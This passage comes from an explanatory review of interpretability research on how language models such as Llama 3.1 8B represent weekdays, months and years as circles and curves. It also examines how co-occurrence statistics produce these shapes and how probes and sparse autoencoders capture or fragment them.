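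*Spokes, not a Ring* also measured sensitivity with the Jacobian, a table of how fast each number in a late activation changes as each number in an early activation changes. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives the overall sensitivity to small changes in any direction. On a grid covering the inside and outside of the ring, Llama's sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, hence the paper's title.

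The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between days than at the days themselves, for small changes in different directions.

| Model | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction outside the ring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

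The evidence for steps is strong in Llama and Mistral, where moving along the ring has several times more effect between days than at them. The spokes are much weaker, since Llama's overall sensitivity varies by only about 12%. GPT-2 XL has only mild steps and no spokes in the overall measure.

Part of the pattern comes from the scores the model gives to day names as possible next words. These scores change a lot as the activation moves around the ring, even when the names are very unlikely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 tokens for day names from the output and repeated the measurement, the changes were much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The pattern also appeared in random sets of other words, so the day names amplify it but don't fully explain it.

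### The time-of-day test

If the ring were a continuous scale for the week, each of the week's 168 hours would span about 2.1 degrees. With each day's average at noon, 11 pm would lie about 24 degrees past that average, almost halfway to the next day's.

Gupta and colleagues measured how far a clock time shifted a day's position on the ring, using sentences that gave both. Early times moved a day towards the previous one and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, equivalent to about three hours, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

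A small shift could still matter to the model, so they tested its effect on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They estimated the hour that the model would predict by combining the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time, such as "7pm" and "19:00". They then made three changes of equal size to the activation at the day's token:

- Moving it along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.
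- Moving it in a random direction changed the hour by less than 0.03 hours.
- Moving it in the direction that separates "late" from "early" sentences, with the part along the ring removed, made the hour 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

The last result makes the test convincing because it shows that the method can detect a change in time. Llama holds information about the time of day at the weekday token, but in directions outside the ring.

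### Doubt between two days

The space between days could instead represent uncertainty. In steering experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, steering the model to a position between two days made it assign some probability to each, which fits this idea.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences, each expressing one of five levels of preference between two days, from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" to "always on Tuesday, never on Monday". They recorded Llama's activation at the final full stop in layer 28. If the ring represented uncertainty, the activations for evenly balanced sentences would lie between the two days on the ring.

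Instead, the activations moved towards the centre. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius as the preference became balanced, but they stayed about as close to the direction of one of the two days as before. As the sentence came to favour the other day, most activations lay along that day's direction and moved outwards again. Uncertainty between two days therefore acts like a weaker version of a single day, in the same direction but closer to the centre. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, gave the same pattern.

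The activations for the balanced sentences formed two groups, one near each day. Their average would fall between the days, where few individual activations lie. Researchers who look only at averages could mistake the two groups for a continuous scale.

The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart, but a position on the ring would be a strange way to represent doubt between them. The point halfway between Monday and Wednesday, for example, is Tuesday, which is neither option. The idea makes most sense for neighbouring days, but their groups overlapped too much to separate cleanly.

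### Ordinary text

In web text, Llama's weekday activations form seven clusters once the shared shift caused by the preceding words is removed. Gupta and colleagues did not rotate the clusters to align them, so the surrounding text must mostly shift the whole ring and seldom rotate it. A point halfway between neighbouring days is about 0.45 ring radii from each, roughly twice the typical spread within a cluster, so few activations should lie there.

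This is evidence against unknown uses of the gaps, as well as the two uses that the researchers tested directly. It doesn't rule out rare uses, since the excerpts were only 16 tokens long and all ended in the name of a day.

### What the experiments leave open

For weekdays in Llama, the evidence favours seven separate states. It is much less clear whether this extends to other concepts, because writers normally name one of seven days and nothing in between. Gupta and colleagues tested no concept that varies continuously, and they suggest colour as a next step. Llama's answers also change smoothly between colour names, but this could have the same explanation as the smooth changes between weekdays.

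Numerical quantities give a better example of meaningful in-between positions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies the activations a language model uses to predict numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The researchers started from the average activation for a mean of 300 and moved towards the one for a mean of 700, both with a standard deviation of 100. When they moved in a straight line, the predicted distribution was much too wide by the time its mean reached 500, but it kept roughly the right width when they followed a curve through the average activations for other means. Unlike a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, a mean of 500 can occur in real inputs, so researchers can compare the steered activation with natural ones.

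The meaning of low sensitivity is also uncertain. Gupta and colleagues used it as a sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces, but they acknowledge that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, propose that later layers remove small disturbances, which arise because features share the same dimensions. In six models, a push along an even mixture of two concept directions typically had to be about 5% larger than a push along one, such as gender, to have the same effect. This is a small difference, and they did not test weekdays. If they are right, a plateau around Tuesday still counts against a continuous scale, because a model that erases small deviations can't use them to tell Tuesday morning from Tuesday evening.

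Finally, a model could have a meaningful path between the days that bends differently from the fitted spline, and sensitivity could be lower along that path. The grid covered the plane-like surface inside and outside the ring, but not the thousands of other dimensions.

### When to steer along a curve

When the target is one of the seven days, following the ring is the same as ordinary steering. For Friday, the formula that Gupta and colleagues used adds Friday's average and subtracts the average for the day in the sentence. Changing Tuesday into Friday therefore doesn't require a curve.

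Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, compared ways of making models mention days of the week while answering unrelated requests. They moved the activation towards random points on a spline through the seven days, including points between days. They also picked random points from flat subspaces centred on the average activation, which include the inside of the ring. Another language model graded the answers on whether they mentioned a day, how fluent they were, how well they followed the request, and how many different days came up. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

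| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Asking for days in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve scored best only in Gemma. In Llama, where researchers have studied the weekday ring most closely, a flat subspace scored higher than the curve, and prompting scored highest. Staying on the curve evidently isn't necessary for producing days, although the score doesn't measure which day each point produced.

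A curve is more useful when the goal is an intermediate value, such as a mean of 500, and real inputs produce activations near that value. For weekdays, the effect of a partial move depends on the layer. Moving Tuesday a third of the way towards Wednesday in layer 2 of Llama would probably leave the model behaving as it does for Tuesday. The same move at the answer position in layer 28 would shift some of the probability to Wednesday.

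## Why does training on text produce these shapes?

A language model is trained only to predict text, so whatever it represents about the calendar, such as January following December, has to come from how people use the words. One of the simplest patterns in that use is which words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that this pattern alone can produce the circle of months and the curve of years. They prove it for word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, and then compare the predicted shapes with a language model's activations.

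### From word counts to a circle

Raw counts of word pairs mostly show which words are common, so Karkada and colleagues compare each count with chance. If Pᵢ is how often word i occurs, and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur within 16 words of each other, the entry for the pair is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The product PᵢPⱼ is the frequency expected if the two words occurred independently. If chance predicts one January–February pair per million and real text contains three, M is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. An entry of 0 means that the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative entry means less often.

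Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, learns embeddings whose dot products come close to these entries, so the table largely determines where the words lie relative to each other.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them, so January and March have the same entry as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change the entry. The months follow this rule closely in English Wikipedia.

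A made-up table for the four seasons shows how the rule leads to a circle:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Three numbers per season are enough to reproduce the table exactly. Winter is (0.71, 0, 0.71), spring is (0, 0.71, 0.71), summer is (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and autumn is (0, −0.71, 0.71). The dot product of winter and spring, for example, is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. The third number is the same for every season, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the average. The first two numbers place the seasons in order around a circle.

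The same thing happens with any number of words spaced evenly around a cycle. Give the word at angle θ the value cos nθ, where n is a whole number, and multiply the table by this list of values. In the row for θ, the words at θ − δ and θ + δ have the same entry, because they are equally far away. Their values add up to

cos n(θ − δ) + cos n(θ + δ) = 2 cos nδ · cos nθ

Each such pair contributes cos nθ times a number that depends only on the gap δ. The whole row therefore gives cos nθ times a constant that is the same for every word. This makes the list of values cos nθ an eigenvector of the matrix, meaning that the matrix only rescales it, and the constant is its eigenvalue. The list of values sin nθ is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

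The best-fitting embeddings use the eigenvectors as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. So each n contributes a cosine and a sine, which together form a Fourier feature.

### Why a flat plot shows a circle and a third dimension shows a bend

The sizes of these circles depend on how quickly the association between words fades as the gap grows. In Wikipedia it fades roughly exponentially, and Karkada and colleagues show that the variance along each direction of the nth pair is then proportional to

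2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

Here σ is the gap, in half-years, over which the association falls to about 37% of its starting value. The table uses σ = 1, or six months.

| Wave | Repeats every | Formula's value | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 12 months | 0.184 | 59% |
| n = 2 | 6 months | 0.049 | 16% |
| n = 3 | 4 months | 0.022 | 7% |

The first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second, so the first two principal components show a plain circle. The third component belongs to the second pair, which rises and falls twice a year. Adding it bends the circle into the shape of a saddle's rim. Modell and colleagues saw similar bends when they plotted the weekday and month rings in three dimensions.

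The formula assumes many closely spaced words. The exact version for twelve months gives a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio cannot exceed 4, however slowly the association fades, so the theory predicts that the bend is always a substantial part of the shape.

Years have a first and a last value, so the waves no longer have to fit into the range a whole number of times. With σ = 1, now measured in units of half the range, the first component rises over most of the range, and the second is highest in the middle and low near both ends. Together they trace a horseshoe, and the smaller waves add ripples to it.

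The waves also explain why linear probes can recover a year or a location so well. Adding up waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can combine the components into an estimate of the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced words on a cycle, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components used. In their Wikipedia embeddings, the error for the years 1900 to 2020 fell at about the predicted rate.

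### Tests on Wikipedia and a language model

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words in a 2.72-billion-word Wikipedia text. They estimated σ from the counts and compared the predicted shapes with these embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In both the embeddings and the activations, the months formed a loop and the years formed an open, rippled curve. When they treated each of the 365 dates as a single word, the embeddings also followed the predicted waves.

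The theory predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their overall scale. Karkada and colleagues attribute the error in scale to the simplifying assumption that the table has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for real text.

Some representations depart from the predicted shapes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations, because each digit is a separate token. For American states, the largest components vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts, except that Gemma's largest component separates two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

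GPT-2's curve of years is harder to reconcile with the theory. Under translation symmetry, 1900 and 1910 would be as far apart as 1989 and 1999, but Modell and colleagues found the later pair more than four times as far apart. The symmetry is therefore at most approximate for years, perhaps because people write about recent years differently.

### The month circle without month pairs

If the circle came only from how often months occur near other months, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to 0, as if the months occurred together only by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original entries that the researchers had deleted. (They left May out when they located the circle, because "may" is also a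 verb.)

Other words still carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often near December than near August, and "beach" more often near August. Such words can restore a missing entry. Suppose the vocabulary is December, January and eight winter words, and every entry in the table is 1 except the four that pair a month with a month, which are set to 0. The best one-dimensional embeddings give each month the value 0.84 and each winter word 1.02. The dot product of December and January is then 0.71, although their entry in the table is 0. With 98 winter words, the dot product rises to 0.96, because the four deleted entries have less influence on the embeddings.

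Karkada and colleagues make the same argument for the general case. They model the time of year as a hidden variable that makes each seasonal word more likely around its own date. The eigenvalues for the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144.

The researchers also recovered the circle from a much smaller table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, without any month pairs. They could not recover it from a table of the months and the number words "one" to "seventeen". This suggests that the circle depends on a large group of words and not just on the twelve names. The researchers selected the seasonal words by how closely they were associated with the months, so other sets of ten words might not work.

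### When overlapping features help each other

Superposition could also explain how the same statistics produce a circle. In the toy networks that arranged five features in a pentagon, the features occurred independently, so any overlap between two directions was noise. In real text, an overlap between the directions for "December" and "Christmas" can be useful, because "December" is evidence that "Christmas" is nearby.

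*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests this with lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Each list records which of 10,000 common words are present, ignoring their order and number. The researchers trained a network to compress the lists into far fewer numbers and then rebuild them. It rebuilds word i as

ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

where w is a word's direction, f is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and b is a bias. The sum runs over all the other words. It is the interference that the toy networks had to remove.

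Interference from other words helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When the word was the only one in the list, the network rebuilt it with a value of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the test passages that contained it, the other words brought the value closer to 1. The network also had a negative bias, which kept words like "December" from producing "Christmas" when it wasn't in the passage.

The months formed a circle in the network's weights, in the same order as in the word lists. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so this circle does not rely on ReLU to separate them. The days of the week also formed a circle in a second dataset, drawn from web text.

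Overlapping directions also need smaller weights. Giving each of 10,000 words its own full-strength direction takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while keeping only the 1,000 directions along which the lists vary most takes about 1,000. Weight decay therefore favours the second solution, and the researchers found groups of related words over a wider range of network sizes when they used it.

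The circle gradually disappeared as the network grew. In an artificial dataset of twelve features with a cyclic pattern, networks with fewer than six dimensions learned a circle, those with six to ten learned pairs of opposite directions, and those with twelve gave each feature its own direction. The months in the Wikipedia experiment also became nearly perpendicular as networks grew, and did so at smaller sizes than the Roman numerals.

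In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, the embeddings have to match the co-occurrence table, so they keep the circle however many dimensions they have. The results differ because the network here is trained to rebuild individual words, while their embeddings are trained to match how often pairs of words occur together. A language model does neither directly, and we can't tell from its month circle alone whether a shortage of dimensions is part of the cause.

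### What distance along a curve means

Co-occurrence explains where the points lie, and Modell and colleagues ask what the distances between them mean. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the values are the 365 days, and the distance between two dates is the number of days from one to the other, going the shorter way around the year. An ordinary feature that is either present or absent is a metric space with only one value.

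They then make two hypotheses. The first is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that small changes in the value produce small changes in the direction. Under this hypothesis, a cycle of values must form a loop and a timeline must form a curve with two ends, although either can bend and stretch. The second hypothesis is that the cosine similarity of nearby values depends only on the distance d between them:

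cosine similarity = g(d²)

where g is a smooth function that decreases as d grows from zero. From these hypotheses they prove that

length of a path on the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path between the values

Two arrows of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If the similarity of two dates d days apart is 1 − 0.0002d² when d is small, neighbouring dates are √0.0004 = 0.02 apart, and a path of 30 daily steps is about 0.6 long. The step length is the same all year, so distance along the loop is proportional to time, though the straight-line distance between two distant dates need not be, because the loop can bend.

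In OpenAI's embedding model, distance along the loop of dates fits this pattern, but cosine similarity stops following the calendar when dates are far apart. Colours fit the pattern only weakly, and years fit it only on a logarithmic scale.

The need for a new scale points to a weakness in the theory. For any single curve, the theorem holds automatically if the distance between two values is defined as the length of the curve between them. A good fit is therefore evidence for the theory only if the distance is defined independently of the curve, as it is for dates. The fits for dates and colours also required reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions with PCA.

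The two theories also conflict in one detail. Under the exponential law that Karkada and colleagues use, similarity at a small gap d falls in proportion to d, not d². The distance between neighbouring points is then proportional to √d, so each time the steps are halved the whole path becomes 1.41 times longer, and it has no definite length. Keeping only the largest few waves makes the curve smooth, so the theorem can hold for a low-dimensional version of the shape even if it fails for the full one.

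The theorem may not apply to weekdays. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B treats the seven days as separate states, and no continuous path connects separate states. The co-occurrence theory is consistent with this result because it predicts only a point for each word, not what lies between the points.

### From word pairs to a language model

Unlike word2vec, a language model changes a word's representation depending on its context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the name of a month, May was out of place on the circle in every layer. When the name followed "The month of the year is", this distortion faded over successive layers. Their theory gives each word a single position, so it can't explain this correction.

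Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how well co-occurrence predicts a transformer's average activations. They predicted how the average activation of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens changes from layer to layer. One prediction replaced the model's attention with its average attention between each pair of tokens, another replaced it with co-occurrence counts, and a third ignored all other tokens. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and true averages, after subtracting the overall average.

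| Prediction based on | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| The token alone | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Predictions from co-occurrence counts come fairly close to the best prediction, but they are only about 0.04 better than predictions from the token alone. Much of the geometry must therefore come from the embeddings and what the MLPs do to them. Co-occurrence may still have shaped the embeddings during training, but this comparison did not test that.

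Adler and colleagues also replaced the attention in three Pythia models with averages that ignore word order, at different stages of training. This made no difference to the models' predictions for roughly the first hundred training steps, but the difference then grew quickly as the models began to use the particular context. So simple statistics may set the initial arrangement, and later training may adjust it.

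The explanation also leaves open why a deep network arranges its embeddings by these statistics instead of storing each association separately, as in a lookup table. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise which points in a graph are connected. The embeddings reflected the distances even between points that never appeared together in training, much as the month circle still appears without month pairs. A lookup table would have fitted the training data equally well, and they show that it can be just as compact.

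They argue that neither the training goal, nor limited capacity, nor the optimiser explains the preference for geometry. In a simple two-layer network, they trace it to a tendency to learn the leading eigenvectors first, but they leave the question open for transformers. Karkada and colleagues' removal experiment also leaves it open, because it used word embeddings rather than a language model trained on altered text.

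In the closest test in a language model, Fu and colleagues put random numbers into a transformer's training text. The model's embeddings still had the waves but not the usable circles.

### Useful shape or by-product?

A circle can also arise because a task requires it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes presence-coding features, which record whether something like the word "December" is present, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Presence-coding features form a shape only if they are correlated in the data and the network has too few dimensions to give each its own, while value-coding features form one because the task requires the quantities they hold.

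The researchers demonstrated the second kind with a network that learned the relative positions of American cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence held no information about the map. A linear probe still predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. The network was normally 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and 22% when they removed those directions. The circles in networks trained on modular addition passed the same test.

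By this standard, the calendar circle in language models looks like a by-product of the text, because the months are correlated as the theory requires and Llama 3.1 8B adds months without using the circle. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, reach a similar conclusion about categories. Words that are close in a hierarchy, such as "tree" and "plant", occur together more often than distant ones. The theory predicts that the largest components separate broad groups, such as animals and plants, and that smaller components separate finer ones. They found this order in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B, and argue that it need not reflect any mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

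A model may or may not use a shape, wherever the shape comes from. It does use the circle of months, since later layers read the month in a date question from its position on the circle. Modell and colleagues argue that the bends are useful too, but Karkada and colleagues get the same bends from word counts without assuming any use for them.

The sizes of the waves might help distinguish between these explanations. If the bends come only from the text, the amplitude formula should predict how large each wave is in every layer. If the model needs sharper distinctions between months, training should make the shorter waves larger than the formula predicts.

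## What do probes and sparse autoencoders make of a multidimensional concept?

Most tools for studying language models, including linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), look for one direction at a time. Probes and SAEs still give sensible-looking results when a concept is represented as a circle, which makes those results easy to misread.

### Reading a circle along one line

Suppose again that the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), and ignore the noise in real activations. A probe for Tuesday takes the dot product of an activation with Tuesday's position. The table shows each day's two coordinates and the probe's output.

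| Day | Probe for Tuesday | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.90 | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The probe detects Tuesday perfectly with a threshold of 0.8. A researcher who trained only this probe could conclude that the model has a separate direction for Tuesday, and would have no evidence of a circle.

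A linear probe can also pick out any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, because a straight line can cut those days off from the rest of the circle. But no linear probe can pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday, even though the two coordinates identify every day. If the curve also bends into a second plane, winding around it at twice the speed, a probe can pick out two separate runs of days, and a third plane allows three. So when a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

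Researchers often test whether a model needs a concept by removing the direction that a probe has found. If the concept lies on a circle, this removes only part of it. For days of the week, with Monday at angle zero, removing the sine makes Tuesday coincide with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. A guess based on the cosine alone would still be right 57% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess.

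Removing the cosine, which is the coordinate a probe for Monday uses, does even less damage, because the sine alone has a different value for each of the seven days. Monday's value is 0, between those of Thursday and Friday, so a linear probe can no longer separate it from the other days. A later layer could still do so with two neurons, one for values above 0 and one for values below.

Even removing several directions at once may not remove a concept completely. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, located a subspace that responds to weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. On prompts where the model gave weekday names a total probability of 90.0% as the next word, removing this subspace lowered the probability to 45.2%, while removing a random subspace left it at 90.0%. The subspace therefore matters to the prediction,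 but the model must also hold information about the answer elsewhere.

### Why training breaks a circle into pieces

An SAE with many entries tends to spread some of them around a circle, although a few would be enough to span the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the most common training penalty favours this. For each activation, the SAE's loss is

½ × (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths of the active entries)

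Suppose λ is 0.1, the dictionary has one entry for each axis, and the activation is Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78). The best strengths are 0.52 and 0.68, each 0.1 below the true value, and the loss is 0.01 for reconstruction error plus 0.12 for the sparsity penalty, or 0.13. If the dictionary also has an entry that points straight at Tuesday, the best choice is that entry alone at strength 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095. The axes could already reconstruct everything the new entry can, but using the new entry reduces the penalty because 0.9 is less than 0.52 + 0.68.

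The proof assumes that the SAE finds the best strengths for every activation. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. If only one entry can be active for the circle, reconstructing every point to within a tenth of the radius takes 32 entries, and halving the error takes 63. Seven exact points need only seven entries, but if the points are noisy or continuous, adding entries keeps reducing the error.

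This could be expensive for the rest of the dictionary, because an entry that refines a common circle can't represent a rarer concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N entries among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, extra entries keep paying off on common curves for so long that the number of features found grows only as

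N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

The best evidence against this scenario comes from the same paper. When the artificial shapes were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre, the loss could keep falling as entries were added, in some cases beyond 10,000 entries. When the distance varied, the loss stopped falling at about two entries per dimension, or four for a circle. This is probably because each entry has a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, Monday at strength 1 doesn't activate an entry pointing at Tuesday, but Monday at strength 2 gives 1.25 and does.

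Real weekday activations do vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues leave open whether large SAEs waste entries in this way. Very fine tiling would produce many entries that point in almost the same direction, but they found few when they checked SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. That check would miss coarser tiling, such as one entry per weekday, because entries for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

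### Capture, tiling and dilution

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an SAE captures a shape if one group of entries, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape spans, reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. For the weekday circle, this means one entry per axis, or two per axis if the circle surrounds the origin, because an entry's strength can't be negative.

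An SAE tiles a shape if its entries cover different parts of it. In the cleanest case, called shattering, the parts hardly overlap, for example when each weekday has its own entry. In dilution, several entries are active at every point, the active set changes gradually along the shape, and no small group of entries represents the whole shape. Dilution mixes the other two arrangements and is the hardest to interpret, because a single entry represents neither an axis nor a particular value.

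The researchers prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains a suitable group of entries, the reconstruction is good, and all the entries are close to perpendicular. For a two-dimensional shape, the cosine similarity between any two entries must be below 1/3. The proof applies to an idealised procedure for computing the strengths, so a trained SAE could meet these conditions and still not capture the shape.

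They then built a test in which they knew the right answer. They made 48 shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They placed each one in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled them all to the same typical size. Each of 2 million artificial activations was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 entries on these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 entries to be active at once, and scored each shape in three steps:

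1. Pick the dictionary direction that explains most of the shape's variation, subtract what it explains, and repeat until there are n directions.
2. Set the strengths of all other entries to zero.
3. Measure how well the remaining entries reconstruct the shape's own contribution to the activations.

A score near 1 when n equals the shape's dimension means that the SAE has captured the shape. The SAEs came closest to this at an intermediate number of active entries. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared entries and each shape was broken up, and when more were active, many of them were redundant at each point. Four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, so a limit on active entries far below ten leaves too few to span them all, and a limit far above ten allows more than are needed. The number of features in a real model's activations varies from token to token,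 so no single limit would suit every token.

### Five kinds of autoencoder on Llama

The same team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and the types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active entries. The team analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. The shapes came from prompts about hex colours, temperatures, ages, places, weekdays and years, and from texts that varied in formality, length or political slant.

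None of the five types captured the shapes compactly. On average, the variance explained kept rising as the researchers allowed more entries and levelled off only well beyond the number of dimensions each shape spans, a pattern called dilution. For weekdays, the strongest entries each responded to a particular day. For years, some entries followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

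Part of the problem is that every type of SAE assumes a certain arrangement of concepts, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues. In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so these types work best if such a boundary can separate each concept from everything else. A flat boundary can separate Tuesday in this way. But if the days lie on a circle centred on the point that stands for no weekday, it can't separate "any weekday" from that point, because a flat boundary with all seven days on one side also has the centre on that side.

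TopK SAEs separate concepts by angle, but use the same number of active entries for every input. Hindupur and colleagues tested them on five clusters of artificial points that had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when it had more active entries than the cluster had dimensions. An SAE with only enough active entries for weekdays would therefore have too few for a concept with 30 dimensions.

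### Finding the pieces that belong together

If an SAE has spread a shape over many entries, researchers can try to regroup them. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles by clustering entries with similar directions. This works if the entries form a chain around the circle, but it fails if the SAE has captured the circle with one entry for each axis, because those two entries are perpendicular and so have a similarity of 0.

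*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the entries' activity instead of their directions. Let sᵢ be 1 if entry i is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The Ising model gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall, so an entry that is active on nearly every token doesn't appear linked to all the others. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the link between i and j after accounting for the other entries, so it leaves out links that exist only because both are tied to a third entry.

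The sign of the couplings shows how the SAE has represented the shape:

- If it has captured the circle, the entries are active together, and the couplings are positive.
- If it has one entry per weekday, an active Tuesday entry rules out the others, and the couplings are negative.
- In dilution, the signs are mixed.

The method ignores sign when it groups entries, so it can find the first two arrangements equally well. Dilution gives a less regular pattern, which is harder to recover.

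The researchers compared five ways to measure how strongly two entries belong together, using the top three entries for each of colours, weekdays and temperatures. Two of the measures, Ising couplings and the probability that one entry is active when another is, clearly separated the three groups, but cosine similarity and the correlation between strengths did not. The test was small, with nine entries chosen in advance. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political slant, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

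By contrast, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tried several grouping methods on vision models, including an Ising-style one, "without great success". On artificial data with 128 known features, they scored how well a group reconstructed its feature, with 1 as a perfect score. Single entries averaged 0.36, and the best grouping method raised this to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the same method reached only 0.59 and another fell from 0.60 to 0.41. This weakness is hard to avoid because entries for two separate concepts are also active together if the concepts often appear in the same text. Detecting negative couplings also takes a lot of text. Two unrelated entries that are each active on one token in 10,000 would coincide on average only once in 100 million tokens, so never seeing them together in a smaller sample is weak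 evidence of a negative coupling.

### Autoencoders built for planes and curves

The alternative is to change the SAE so that its basic unit can represent a whole shape. In a block-sparse autoencoder, each unit is a block of a few directions. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks, not to how many directions each one uses. For Tuesday, a weekday block would have the coordinates 0.62 and 0.78. The block's overall strength is 1 for every day, so it detects any weekday, and the coordinates identify which one.

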